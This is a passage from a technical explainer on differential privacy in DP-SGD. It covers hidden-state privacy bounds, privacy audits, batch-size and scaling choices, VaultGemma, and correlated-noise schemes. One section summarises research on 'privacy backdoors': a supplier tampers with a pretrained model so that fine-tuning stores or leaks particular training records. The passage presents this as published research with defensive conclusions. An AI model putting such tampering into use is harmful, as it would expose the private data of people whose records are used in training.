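| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 18 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1.4 | 92 | 6.6 |

However long this run lasts, the final model reveals only as much as 199 published rounds would.

### Proven limits for convex losses

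Ye and Shokri (2022), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*, proved a limit of this kind for training in small batches over many epochs. They assume a strongly convex, smooth loss function, a small enough learning rate, and a cap on how far one record can change the gradient. In their proof, rounds that use the target record add to the privacy loss, and the other rounds reduce it. The bound approaches its limit exponentially fast as the number of epochs grows.

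One of their examples has 50 records in 25 batches, which the trainer uses in the same order every epoch. With this example's settings, their theorem limits the Rényi loss for a record in the last batch to about 1.2 times the loss from a single participation, no matter how many epochs training runs. For a record in the first batch, the limit is about 0.2 times the single-participation loss, because 24 more rounds of noise follow its final participation. Composition would add the full single-participation loss again in every epoch. The two methods differ much less if training finishes within a few epochs.

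Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, showed that the loss can stop growing without strong convexity. They assume that every record's loss is convex and smooth, with gradients no longer than a fixed length, here C. They also require the trainer to keep the parameters inside a convex region of diameter D, by moving the model back to the nearest point of the region whenever a step takes it outside. For n records, and within certain ranges of the noise level and of the order α, the Rényi loss is then at most a constant times

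α · (q²/σ²) · min(T, Dn/(ηC)).

The bound on the privacy loss grows like the ordinary composed loss for up to Dn/(ηC) rounds, then stays flat. The bound is provably tight up to a constant factor, so the actual loss also grows before that point.

The turning point is roughly the number of rounds the target would need to push two runs to opposite ends of the region. With batch size b, the target moves the model by at most ηC/b in each round it participates in, and it participates in a fraction b/n of the rounds. The expected movement is at most ηC/n per round, so at that maximum rate, covering the distance D takes Dn/(ηC) rounds.

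The proof looks only at the last k rounds. Whatever happened earlier, the two models are at most D apart when those rounds begin. Two costs remain:

- The target may participate again in the last k rounds. Composition charges for this in proportion to k · C²/n².
- The noise of the last k rounds has to hide the initial gap of up to D. Spreading the gap over the rounds gives a cost in proportion to D²/(η²k).

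The first term rises with k and the second falls. They are equal at k = Dn/(ηC), which gives the turning point. Neither term depends on the total number of rounds.

In practice, the bound may not level off until long after training ends. With n = 60,000 and D = η = C = 1, it levels off after about 60,000 rounds, or 600 epochs at q = 0.01, ignoring the constant factor. With D = 10 and η = 0.1, it takes six million rounds. Under strong convexity, the bound levels off sooner, after about 1/(ηλ) rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, so ηλ = 0.01 would give a few hundred rounds or more. If the trainer gradually lowers the learning rate, the bound keeps rising, but more slowly.

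*High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues, 2025) points out that many such bounds require restrictive curvature values or leave their constants unstated, which makes it hard to tell whether they help in a real run. The paper instead approximates the privacy loss directly for linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The approximation replaces the training steps with a continuous process, and the paper conjectures, but does not prove, that the two have the same distribution in high dimensions.

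### What remains without convexity

A neural network's training loss has ridges, where the curvature is negative. If two models lie on either side of a ridge, gradient steps move them apart, and one step can multiply the gap between them by as much as 1 + ηM. Noise from later rounds still helps hide the gap, but the gap may grow faster than the noise can hide it.

Keeping the models in a bounded region still limits the privacy loss, because two models can never be more than D apart and the last round always adds noise. *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound for smooth non-convex loss functions that relies mainly on this argument. The largest term in the bound is the privacy loss from hiding a gap of (1 + ηM)D with the noise of a single round.

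At the settings of their own experiments, with a learning rate of 0.1, noise of 0.002 on the average gradient and D = 20, the bound on the Rényi loss for a limited region exceeds five billion times α. Their bound without a limited region grows with every round, but with batches of 100 it would take at least 25 million rounds to get that high. These settings would give hardly any privacy in any case, since they amount to σ = 0.01.

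More noise would not make the bound useful, because it lowers the composed loss in the same proportion. Hiding D behind the last round's noise gives μ of at least Db/(ησC), while composition gives about q√T/σ. The two are equal at

T = (Dn/(ηC))²,

the square of the turning point for convex losses. With n = 60,000 and D = η = C = 1, composition gives the better guarantee for the first 3.6 billion rounds.

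Chien and Li found a tighter bound in 2024, also for a bounded region. Liang and colleagues describe it as the solution to an optimisation problem, with no general formula. Using noise from many rounds to hide the gap, rather than only the last round's noise, can also lower μ. If each round can stretch the gap by at most 1 per cent, μ falls about sevenfold at best, and composition still gives a smaller μ for some 70 million rounds in the example. If each round can double the gap, μ falls by only 13 per cent.

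*Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (Chien, Chen and Li, 2026) extends this approach to a method that trains on changes in the loss instead of gradients. Its bound for non-convex losses also has to be computed numerically. Chien, Chen and Li agree that, for practical run lengths, a guarantee based only on the last round's noise is usually weaker than one from composition.

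In *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim a bound on the privacy loss that levels off for smooth non-convex losses, even without a bounded region. This cannot be right for a constant learning rate, because linear losses meet the theorem's assumptions and their privacy loss grows like √T without limit.

The proof appears to divide the gap incorrectly among the rounds. Under its formula, the noise in the first round would have to hide more than the whole gap that exists at that point. The paper's limit on the loss for a learning rate that shrinks like 1/T is sound, but ordinary composition gives a slightly lower limit. In that setting the noise stays the same size while the updates shrink, so later rounds reveal less and less even if the trainer publishes them.

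### Losses built to preserve the evidence

Annamalai's *It's Our Loss* (2024) ruled out any general improvement for non-convex losses. DP-SGD's guarantee has to hold for every loss function, so Annamalai designed a loss that runs the attacker's test during training and stores the result in the model.

The model has one parameter. Its nearest multiple of ten stores the evidence so far, and the remainder is the latest noisy measurement, v. In each round, the gradients change the parameter as follows:

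1. They split it into the stored evidence and v.
2. They compute the logarithm of how many times as likely v is with the target in the dataset as without it, ln(1 − q + q · e^((v − 1/2)/σ²)).
3. They round this up to two decimals, multiply it by 1,000 and add it to the stored evidence.
4. They remove v, so that the remainder can hold the next measurement.

With q = 0.01 and σ = 1, a measurement of 1.34 has a log-likelihood ratio of 0.013, which rounds up to 0.02 and adds 20 to the stored evidence. If the next measurement is −0.6, the parameter becomes 19.4. The following round decodes 19.4 as stored evidence of 20 and a measurement of −0.6.

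The final parameter holds the sum of the log-likelihood ratios from all the rounds. This sum is the best possible test statistic for an attacker with the transcript, so the final model reveals as much as the transcript does. With random batches, if the parameter stored only the sum of the noisy gradients, the attacker would have only their plain average, which is a weaker test statistic.

When C = 1, clipping prevents any single record from adding 20 to the parameter, so the construction divides the change among all the records in the batch, which requires a very large dataset. Annamalai tested it on ten billion identical records plus the target, with 100 rounds at q = 0.1 and 1,024 rounds at q = 0.01. For theoretical values of ε from 1 to 10, the ε measured from the final model matched the theoretical value.

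This is a worst-case loss function that nobody would use to train a real model. It shows that no theorem can guarantee a smaller ε for every loss function, but Annamalai leaves open whether the loss functions of ordinary neural networks have some property that would allow a smaller ε.

Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, found a limit to such constructions. In their worst case, the target participates only in the first round. All other gradients have the maximum length, and their direction depends on which side of a threshold the model is on. The threshold is the midpoint that best separates runs with the target from runs without it, so the first round's outcome influences every later round.

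If the batch is large compared with the noise, these gradients preserve the evidence, and 25 rounds later the final model reveals as much as the first round did. With a small batch, the noise partly erases the evidence, and the measured privacy loss settles at a constant above zero but below the composed bound. A proof for small batches might therefore give a better guarantee even without convexity. Cebere and colleagues note that Annamalai's construction implicitly assumes large batches. DP-SGD often uses batches of hundreds of records with σ near 1, and in that range a better guarantee would have to rely on some property of the loss functions used in practice.

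The constant also matters for machine unlearning, which tries to remove a record's influence from a trained model. One proposed method keeps training with noise but without the record. For non-convex losses in general, this method cannot guarantee complete removal, however long the extra training lasts.

### Audits of honestly trained models

Cebere and colleagues also audited networks with ordinary losses and real training data. The auditor planted a gradient of length C along a single coordinate, as in the transcript audits, but chose the gradient before training and saw only the starting and final models. The test statistic was how far that coordinate had moved. No real record produced this gradient, so the audit measured what an ordinary model can reveal about a worst-case gradient.

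When the auditor planted the gradient in all 250 rounds, the measured ε matched the composed bound for two image classifiers on CIFAR-10. In networks this large, the real gradients hardly affect the chosen coordinate, so it behaves as it would under a linear loss. In a network with only 68 parameters, the measured ε fell short of the bound when the auditor chose the coordinate at random, but came close when the auditor first simulated the training and chose the coordinate that moved least.

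When the planted gradient appeared in only every fifth or every twenty-fifth round, the measured ε fell below the theoretical ε, and it fell further as the gaps between appearances grew. Cebere and colleagues kept the theoretical ε the same by lengthening the runs so that the gradient still appeared 250 times, and by assuming that the attacker knew the batches.

Adding up the signal and noise across rounds predicts this. With one participation every k rounds, the coordinate contains the same total signal but k times as much noise variance, so μ falls by a factor of √k. When k = 25, if the transcript has μ = 1 and ε = 4.4, the final model would have μ = 0.2 and ε of about 0.7. The lower figure cannot be guaranteed, because the planted gradient could in principle influence the real gradients in the other rounds, as it does in the worst-case construction.

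In all these tests, planted gradients revealed more than the older method of planting a mislabelled image and checking the final model's loss on it, so a low ε from the older method is weak evidence that withholding the intermediate models protects people. But the stronger audits don't show that ordinary records leak as much as a planted gradient.

### A tampered starting model

Many people download a pretrained model and train it further on their own data, a step called fine-tuning. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) showed that whoever supplies the model can make a real record behave like the planted gradient by altering the model so that one internal unit responds strongly to the target record and not at all to any other.

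Whenever the target is in a batch, nearly all of its clipped gradient falls on the weights connected to that unit. In other rounds, those weights receive only noise. The altered model keeps misclassifying the target, so the target's gradient stays large throughout training. The attacker compares the values of those weights before and after fine-tuning, and can infer the values by querying the final model on the target.

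Feng and Tramèr applied this to a CIFAR-10 classifier in which the victim trained only the last layer, with q = 0.01 and σ = 1. The table compares the theoretical ε with the ε that the attack achieves at δ = 10⁻⁵. The third column is the signal-to-noise ratio of a plain average over all rounds.

| Epochs | Theoretical ε | q√T/σ | ε from the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 27 | 3 | 0.52 | 2.2 |
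| 69 | 5 | 0.83 | 3.6 |
| 156 | 8 | 1.25 | 5.8 |

The final model reveals between 64 and 73 per cent of the theoretical ε, and the figure does not level off as training continues. Feng and Tramèr calculated these values from the probability distributions instead of attacking thousands of trained models. They assumed that the target's whole gradient falls on the chosen weights. In their fine-tuning experiments at least 97 per cent of it did, which lowers the results only slightly.

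Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the plain average. The weights store only the sum of the noisy gradients, and the values in the last column are close to what q√T/σ alone would give. The Rényi accountant used to compute the theoretical values also overestimates ε somewhat. The plain average loses less when there is more noise, and Feng and Tramèr found that the attack came closer to the theory in that case.

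Without privacy noise, a tampered model can store whole training records. Feng and Tramèr built units that respond to a single record, copy it into their weights through the gradient, and then switch off so that later rounds cannot overwrite it. They recovered recognisable photographs from a fine-tuned image model and nearly exact questions from a fine-tuned language model. The tampering made the models less accurate, which a victim might notice. On one image dataset, test accuracy fell from 91 to 83 per cent.

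A trainer who uses a model from an untrusted source should therefore assume that the full composed ε applies, even if nobody else sees the intermediate models. This makes it risky to accept a large ε, such as the value above 8 that Feng and Tramèr cite from a deployed system, in the hope that the actual leakage is small.

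## How many rounds should a trainer run on a fixed budget?

A trainer who must account for the total privacy loss across all rounds can still choose between a few rounds with little noise in each and many rounds with more noise in each. With full batches, this choice makes almost no difference to the noise in the finished model, because the trainer averages the rounds just as an attacker does.

### The model as a sum of noisy gradients

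With plain gradient steps, the final model is the starting model minus the learning rate times the sum of the noisy gradients. Pillutla and colleagues treat private training in general as estimating such running sums, with weights if the learning rate changes. Over T rounds, the noise in the sum grows like √T, while the component that the records' gradients share grows like T.

The attacker looks in this sum for one record, which contributes at most C per round. The trainer looks for what all n records have in common. Suppose that the average of their clipped gradients has length aC and keeps the same direction. With full batches, the trainer's signal-to-noise ratio along that direction is

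an√T/σ = anμ.

For n = 60,000, a = 0.1 and μ = 1, this ratio is 6,000, compared with 1 for an attacker testing for a single record.

The trainer's one disadvantage is not knowing the direction beforehand, so the model takes on noise in every coordinate, as does an attacker's reconstruction of an unknown record. With 1.5 million parameters, the whole noise vector is about 1,200 times as long as the noise along one direction, so the signal is only about five times as long as the whole noise vector. That ratio shrinks with more parameters and grows with more records.

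A pattern that appears in k records has a ratio of at most kμ. Private training can therefore learn patterns that many records share, but by design it learns very little about a pattern that appears in only one.

### Few rounds or many

With full batches, the trainer divides each noisy sum by n and multiplies it by η, which leaves noise of ησC/n on each parameter. After T rounds this has grown to ησC√T/n. A fixed total μ requires σ = √T/μ, so the accumulated noise is

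ηTC/(μn).

The number of rounds, T, appears only in the product ηT, which measures how far training goes. A constant gradient of length g would move the model by ηTg. In the table, the number of rounds varies while ηT stays at 10, with n = 60,000, C = 1 and μ = 1.

| Rounds T | Learning rate η | σ | Noise on each parameter, one round | Noise on each parameter, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.000017 | 0.00017 |
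| 1,000 | 0.01 | 31.6 | 0.0000053 | 0.00017 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.0000017 | 0.00017 |

On a fixed privacy budget, a trainer who runs 10,000 rounds instead of 100 adds ten times as much noise to each gradient. If each step is also a hundredth of the size, the total noise added to the model over training is the same.

This calculation treats the loss as a constant slope. Real losses curve, and in a valley later steps partly correct earlier noise. If the curvature is λ and the steps are small, the noise on a parameter settles at about

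C√(ηT/(2λ)) / (μn),

which still depends on ηT and not on T alone. Meanwhile, the distance to the bottom of the valley shrinks by a factor of e^(−ληT). With λ = 1 and ηT = 10, that distance is already down to 0.005 per cent of what it was. Going on to ηT = 40 would double the noise and gain almost nothing.

Curvature also sets a minimum number of rounds. If the steepest direction has curvature M, a step size η above 2/M makes each step overshoot by more than the last, so covering a distance ηT takes at least ηTM/2 rounds. For ηT = 10 and M = 100, the minimum is 500 rounds. With full batches, running well beyond the minimum mainly adds computing time, because each round computes a gradient for every record.

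Averaging can't remove the error from clipping. Suppose that three records have gradients of −1, −1 and 4 for a model with one parameter. Their mean is 0.67, but clipping at C = 1 turns the 4 into a 1, and the mean becomes −0.33. The model then moves the wrong way in every round. Raising C to 4 would solve this but add four times as much noise.

*How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) shows that clipping errors are small when the records' gradients are similar, because clipping then mostly shortens the average gradient without changing its direction. The remaining error depends on how much the gradients differ, and the paper's bound on it does not shrink as the number of rounds grows.

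### Why small batches cost accuracy

Sampling batches at random reduces computing and, in the limit of large σ, adds almost no privacy noise to the weights. The total privacy loss is then μ ≈ q√T/σ, so the trainer can lower σ in proportion to q. But the trainer also divides the noisy sum by qn instead of n, which magnifies the noise by 1/q. The two effects cancel, so the noise in the weights is ηTC/(μn), the same as with full batches.

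In *Subsampling is not Magic*, Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024) proved that this cancellation, which others had already used as a rule of thumb, becomes exact as the number of rounds goes to infinity at a fixed (ε, δ). In their numerical tests with finite runs, σ/q was always above the full-batch value, and the excess was largest for the smallest batches. The excess disappeared sooner when ε was small, because a small ε requires a large σ.

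The next table shows the excess, calculated with the limit formula for sampled batches. Every row has μ = 1, the same ηT and 100 passes through 60,000 records, so the number of gradients is the same in each row.

| Batch size | Rounds | σ | Noise in the weights, relative to full batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 100 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 6,000 | 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.02 |
| 600 | 10,000 | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 60 | 100,000 | 0.65 | 2.0 |

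The excess arises because the trainer has to add enough noise to stop the best attacker, who gives extra weight to the highest measurements, while the model contains only a plain average of the noisy gradients.

For a fixed amount of computing, fewer rounds with larger batches leave less noise in the model, as long as there are enough rounds to keep the steps small. If the number of rounds is fixed instead, smaller batches save a lot of computing. At 10,000 rounds, batches of 6,000 need a tenth of the gradients that full batches do and leave only about 0.3 per cent more noise. Räisä and colleagues conclude that sampling is useful because it saves computation, not because it makes private models more accurate.

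Small batches also add sampling noise, because a random sample of records does not represent the full dataset perfectly. This noise is minor for a model with 1.5 million parameters. In the row with batches of 600, the privacy noise vector is at least 60 times as long as the sampling noise vector.

Practitioners noticed that large batches help before anyone explained why. Räisä and colleagues cite three earlier papers that found this, including one by De and colleagues, who trained private image classifiers in 2022. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues give the privacy guarantee for those classifiers as ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

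Gaponov and colleagues measured how much privacy changes the best batch size. They trained a language model with 30 million parameters on one pass through about 586,000 text sequences. Without privacy, batches of 32 to 64 sequences worked best, giving between 9,000 and 18,000 rounds. With privacy at ε = 8, the best batches had 1,024 to 4,096 sequences, depending on the optimiser, giving between about 140 and 570 rounds. The largest batches, which gave only 36 rounds, did worse. On CIFAR-10, the best batches had 5,000 to 10,000 images with privacy and 256 or fewer without it.

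The language results come from single runs, and the formula for accumulated noise does not apply exactly to most of the optimisers tested, because they do more than add up noisy gradients. But the shift is much too large for either limitation to explain. Even at the best settings, the private language model's loss was 6.33, compared with 4.10 for a non-private model of the same size trained at the same batch size.

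### Scaling laws

A trainer with a fixed computing budget has to divide it among model size, batch size and the number of rounds. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many small training runs, that predict the loss for each division. The best-known laws apply to training without privacy noise.

To fit the laws in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels. They assumed that the loss depends on the batch size only through the noise-batch ratio, because privacy noise far outweighs sampling noise. This ratio is the noise on the mean gradient (σ divided by the batch size, when C = 1). The assumption let them train every model with batches of 1,024 and use a privacy accountant to find which larger batches, at which ε, would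 give the same ratio. They expect this shortcut to underestimate the benefit of large batches, if anything.

With a budget of 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. For ε between 1 and 10, the trainer should usually process between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, while the usual advice for non-private models is 20. In one comparison with 10 million records, a setup close to what non-private scaling laws recommend (335 million parameters, 7,500 rounds and batches of 1,295) performed very badly at most values of ε. The best private settings matched the strongest of three conventional choices with a fifth of the computation.

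More compute eventually stops helping. With 100 million records and ε = 1, the loss levelled off at about 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. The formula for accumulated noise suggests why. Once the batches are large enough, the noise depends on ηTC/(μn), and only more records or a larger μ can reduce it further. A bigger model adds noisy coordinates, and longer training increases the distance over which the noise accumulates.

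However, many combinations of model size, batch size and rounds came within 1 per cent of the lowest loss, so a trainer doesn't have to find the exact optimal number of rounds.

### VaultGemma

Google used these laws to plan VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that it trained privately from the start. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, give the settings:

| Setting | Value |
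|---|---|
| Rounds | 100,000 |
| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Noise multiplier σ | 0.614 |
| ε | at most 2.0 |
| δ | at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Unit of protection | one sequence of 1,024 tokens |

The run processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter. Its training data contained 13 trillion tokens, so if the run used all of them, each sequence appeared in about four rounds. The final loss was within 1 per cent of the prediction.

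A σ of 0.614 is less risky than it looks because each sequence had only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a given batch. The noise on the mean gradient was about a millionth of C in each parameter, which gives a noise vector of length 0.04C over a billion parameters.

The limit formula does not work for this run. It would give an ε of about 0.3 instead of the reported 2.0, because it counts only the gradual accumulation of small losses. At such a small δ, nearly all of the reported ε covers a rare event, in which the noise in one of the few rounds that include a given sequence points strongly in the same direction as that sequence's gradient. Doubling the number of rounds would make this event twice as likely but, by a rough calculation, would raise ε only to about 2.15. In an ordinary Gaussian run, it would multiply μ by √2. Compute limited the number of rounds in this run more than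 privacy did.

The ε = 2 guarantee is narrower than it looks because it treats each sequence as a separate record. Google split long documents into several sequences and sampled some documents up to seven times. For seven copies of one text, the general rule for groups of records gives ε = 14 and a much larger δ. If the run used all the data, the guarantee's own δ is also about one divided by the number of sequences, while the usual advice is to set it far lower. In Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say user-level protection would be better where data clearly belong to particular users. Tested on about a million training samples, the model completed none from memory, even approximately, while every earlier non-private Gemma model completed some.

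The table compares VaultGemma's test scores, in per cent, with those of two non-private models of similar size.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna say this roughly matches non-private models from about five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap to Gemma 3, which is a newer generation trained on different data.

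*JAX-Privacy* (2026), a paper on the software behind VaultGemma, reports that Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters, but VaultGemma is the only private pre-training run it names. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) used VaultGemma to study how private pre-training affects factual accuracy. Its articles contained a smaller share of correct claims than those of non-private Gemma models.

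Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with six billion parameters on new encyclopedia articles. For articles about AI, 37.7 per cent of the model's claims were correct without privacy, 33.8 per cent at ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent at ε = 8. The figure before fine-tuning was 32.9 per cent, so at ε = 8 the model had apparently learned almost nothing about these topics. A fact had to appear several times in the data before a private model learned it, as one would expect from the limit of kμ for a pattern in k records. The models made false claims about what they had failed to learn, rather than just leaving it out.

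### Averaging successive models

Trainers can also average the noise more directly with momentum, a common addition to gradient descent that replaces each noisy gradient with a running average of recent ones. This reduces the noise, but the older gradients were computed on earlier versions of the model, so the average can point in an outdated direction. An attacker who takes a plain average of drifting gradients has the same problem. When Gaponov and colleagues trained language models privately, changing the length of the running average from about 5 to 20 rounds changed their method's loss by only about 0.1 or less.

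The trainer can also average the models from the last part of the run and release the result. This uses no extra privacy budget under the usual guarantee, which covers the whole transcript. Averaging helps once the model is near a minimum and has stopped improving, so that the noise just moves it around. If each step multiplies earlier noise by 0.99, averaging the last 2,000 models reduces the noise to about a third of its level in the final model. While the model is still improving steadily, averaging pulls the result back towards earlier, worse models.

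Averaging models weakens privacy for a trainer who relies on the smaller μ guaranteed for the final model alone. In the earlier quadratic example, the final model's μ levelled off at 1.4, but the average of all the models from 10,000 rounds brings back the target's earlier contributions and has a μ of about 10, the same as the transcript.

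## Can noise cancel in the model without helping an attacker?

Averaging successive models reduces noise that has already entered them. A trainer can also use correlated noise, in which each round subtracts part of the noise that earlier rounds added. Less noise then builds up in the model, because the model depends on the running sum of the noisy gradients.

An attacker who sees every round can undo the subtraction, so the trainer has to start with more noise to keep the same guarantee. The subtraction still helps overall when each record takes part in only a few rounds that are far apart, but not when every record takes part in every round.

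### An example with two rounds

Let the clipping norm be 1. The trainer draws independent noise z₁ and z₂ and releases

g₁ + z₁ and g₂ + z₂ − λz₁,

where g₁ and g₂ are the sums of clipped gradients. With λ = 0.5, the two releases add up to g₁ + g₂ + 0.5z₁ + z₂. If z₁ and z₂ each have variance 1, the noise in this sum has variance 1.25, compared with 2 for independent noise.

The attacker can add half of the first release to the second, which gives g₂ + 0.5g₁ + z₂. This sum and the first release have independent noise, but both contain the first gradient, at full size in the first release and half size in the sum. A record that takes part only in the first round therefore has a signal of length √(1 + 0.25) = √1.25 instead of 1. To keep μ at 1, the trainer has to raise the variance of z₁ and z₂ to 1.25.

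Even with this extra noise, the second running sum has a variance of only 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56. The first running sum is slightly noisier than before.

If the record takes part in both rounds with the same gradient, the attacker's two measurements contain 1 and 1.5 times that gradient. The squared signal is 1 + 2.25 = 3.25, compared with 2 for independent noise. The table shows the noise variances that keep μ at 1.

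| Noise | Participations | Variance after round 1 | Variance after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Correlated | 1 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Independent | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Correlated | 2 | 3.25 | 4.06 |

With two participations, the correlated noise is worse after both rounds.

### The privacy proof

For a run of any length, let G be the matrix whose rows are the true gradients, and Z a matrix of independent Gaussian noise. The trainer releases

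G + C⁻¹Z.

Here C is a matrix, not the clipping norm. In the example, both C and C⁻¹ have ones on the diagonal. Below the diagonal, C has 0.5 and C⁻¹ has −0.5.

Multiplying the transcript by C turns it into

CG + Z.

Anyone who knows C can convert either form into the other, so the two contain the same information. The second form, CG + Z, is a single Gaussian release whose μ is the sensitivity of CG divided by the standard deviation of Z. An attacker who undoes the correlation gets CG + Z, so the guarantee already covers this attack.

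A record that takes part in one round changes one row of G, and CG changes by the matching column of C. The sensitivity is then the length of the longest column. If the record takes part in several rounds, the matching columns add up and can reinforce one another.

In real training, later gradients depend on earlier noisy ones. C has only zeros above its diagonal, so each row of CG uses only gradients that the trainer has already computed. Pillutla and colleagues can therefore apply the theorem that this dependence does not weaken a Gaussian privacy guarantee. They credit the proof to Denisov and colleagues (2022).

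### How much noise can cancel?

Suppose each round adds independent noise Z and subtracts λ times the previous round's Z. In the running sum, the newest Z then has weight 1 and every older one has weight 1 − λ. An attacker who undoes the subtraction sees a record's gradient with weight 1 in its own round and weights λ, λ² and so on in the following rounds. The squares of these weights sum to at most 1/(1 − λ²), so the trainer has to multiply the variance of Z by that factor to compensate.

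With λ = 0.99, this factor is about 50. After 10,000 rounds, the noise in the running sum still has a standard deviation of only 10, compared with 100 for independent noise at the same μ = 1. Pillutla and colleagues show that the best λ is about 1 − 1/√T. With this λ, the noise in the sum grows like the fourth root of T instead of the square root.

Cancelling all the noise from earlier rounds (λ = 1) is as bad as using independent noise. Each model then contains the noise of just one round, but a record's contribution stays in every model after its own round. An attacker can average up to T of these models, so the trainer has to make the noise √T times larger.

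### Keeping participations apart

Privacy limits how much any correlation can help. If a record takes part k times with the same gradient of length 1, the final sum contains k times that gradient. The attacker can calculate this sum, so for μ = 1 the noise in it needs a standard deviation of at least k. Independent noise gives a standard deviation of √(kT). These are equal when k = T, and Pillutla and colleagues prove that independent noise is then optimal.

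The next table gives the standard deviation of the noise in the final sum. The values come from these formulas, for evenly spaced participations over 10,000 rounds with μ = 1 and λ = 0.99.

| Participations | Spacing in rounds | Independent noise | Correlated noise | Least possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 316 | 32 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 146 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3,160 | 1,400 | 1,000 |
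| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 14,000 | 10,000 |

The benefit shrinks as a record's participations get closer together, because the effect of one overlaps with the effect of the next. At λ = 0.99, a record's gradient keeps 37 per cent of its original weight after 100 rounds and takes about 460 rounds to fall to 1 per cent.

Trainers therefore require any two uses of the same record to be at least b rounds apart. In a data centre, they can do this by going through fixed batches in the same order every epoch. In federated learning, each phone can store the round in which it last took part and not take part again until at least b rounds later. The guarantee also needs a cap on the number of participations. Unless the trainer sets a lower cap, b and the length of the run determine it.

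### From trees to buffers

The first designs addressed a different problem, publishing a running count while people's data keep arriving. In 2010 and 2011, several groups proposed tree aggregation for this. Applied to eight gradients, the method makes them the leaves of a binary tree in which every higher node holds the sum of the leaves below it. The trainer adds independent noise to each node. The sum of the first seven gradients is then the node for gradients 1 to 4, plus the node for 5 and 6, plus the leaf for 7, so it contains three noise terms instead of seven.

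Each gradient appears in every node from its leaf to the top of the tree, which is log₂T + 1 nodes. Any running sum combines at most log₂T nodes. The standard deviation of the noise in a running sum is therefore at most √(log₂T · (log₂T + 1)) times that of one independent round. For 1,024 rounds, this is 10.5 times, compared with 32 for independent noise. The trainer must store about log₂T noise vectors, each as large as the model.

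In 2021, Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues introduced DP-FTRL, the version for training models. FTRL stands for "follow the regularised leader", a method that chooses each model from the sum of all past gradients. Without limits on the parameters, FTRL gives the same models as gradient descent, so DP-FTRL in this form is DP-SGD with correlated noise.

Later designs optimise the correlation. Let A be the matrix that turns gradients into running sums, with ones on and below its diagonal. Factorising it as A = BC makes the noise in the running sums equal to BZ. For a single participation, the noise in the worst running sum is proportional to the longest row of B times the longest column of C, and a computer can search for the factors that minimise this product. At the minimum, the noise is between ln(2T + 1)/π and 1 + ln(T)/π times that of one independent round. Ten times as many rounds therefore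 add about 0.7 to this multiple, while independent noise grows by a factor of 3.2.

Finding the best matrix is practical only for up to a few thousand rounds. Toeplitz matrices, in which every diagonal has a constant value, avoid the search because the best one has a known formula. Each round subtracts 1/2 of the previous round's independent noise, 1/8 of the noise from the round before that, then 1/16, 5/128 and so on. Over an endless run, these fractions add up to one, so all the noise eventually cancels. After 100 rounds, about 6 per cent of a round's noise is left in the running sum. The total noise is at most one unit above the optimum for any T, but the trainer has to store or regenerate the noise from every earlier round.

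Banded matrices limit this memory. With b bands, a record's gradient appears in only b rows of CG each time the record participates, and the trainer needs to store b − 1 earlier noise vectors. If a record participates k times, at least b rounds apart, each participation affects different rows, and the squared sensitivity is at most k times that of a single participation. But for a fixed b, the known upper bound on the noise grows like √T, so a long single pass may need many bands.

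Buffered linear Toeplitz schemes, which Dvijotham and colleagues proposed in 2024, come close to the best Toeplitz matrix with much less memory. They approximate its slowly shrinking coefficients by a sum of a few exponential curves. Each curve needs one buffer, a single vector that summarises all the earlier noise. Every round, the trainer multiplies the buffer by a constant and then adds the newest noise.

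The table compares the designs over 2,048 rounds with one participation per record. It gives the noise in the worst running sum, relative to the noise in one independent round. The figure for subtracting part of the last noise comes from the formula above, and the others come from Pillutla and colleagues.

| Design | Noise | Growth with T | Stored or regenerated noise vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 45.3 | √T | 0 |
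| Part of the last noise subtracted | 6.8 | fourth root of T | 1 |
| Basic tree | at most 11.5 | log T | about 11 |
| Optimised matrix | 3.18 | log T | up to 2,047 |
| Best Toeplitz matrix | 3.49 | log T | up to 2,047 |
| Toeplitz with four buffers | 3.49 | log T, with enough buffers | 4 |

For a model with a billion four-byte parameters, four buffers take 16 gigabytes, while 2,047 noise vectors would take about eight terabytes.

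### Accuracy, and Google's keyboard

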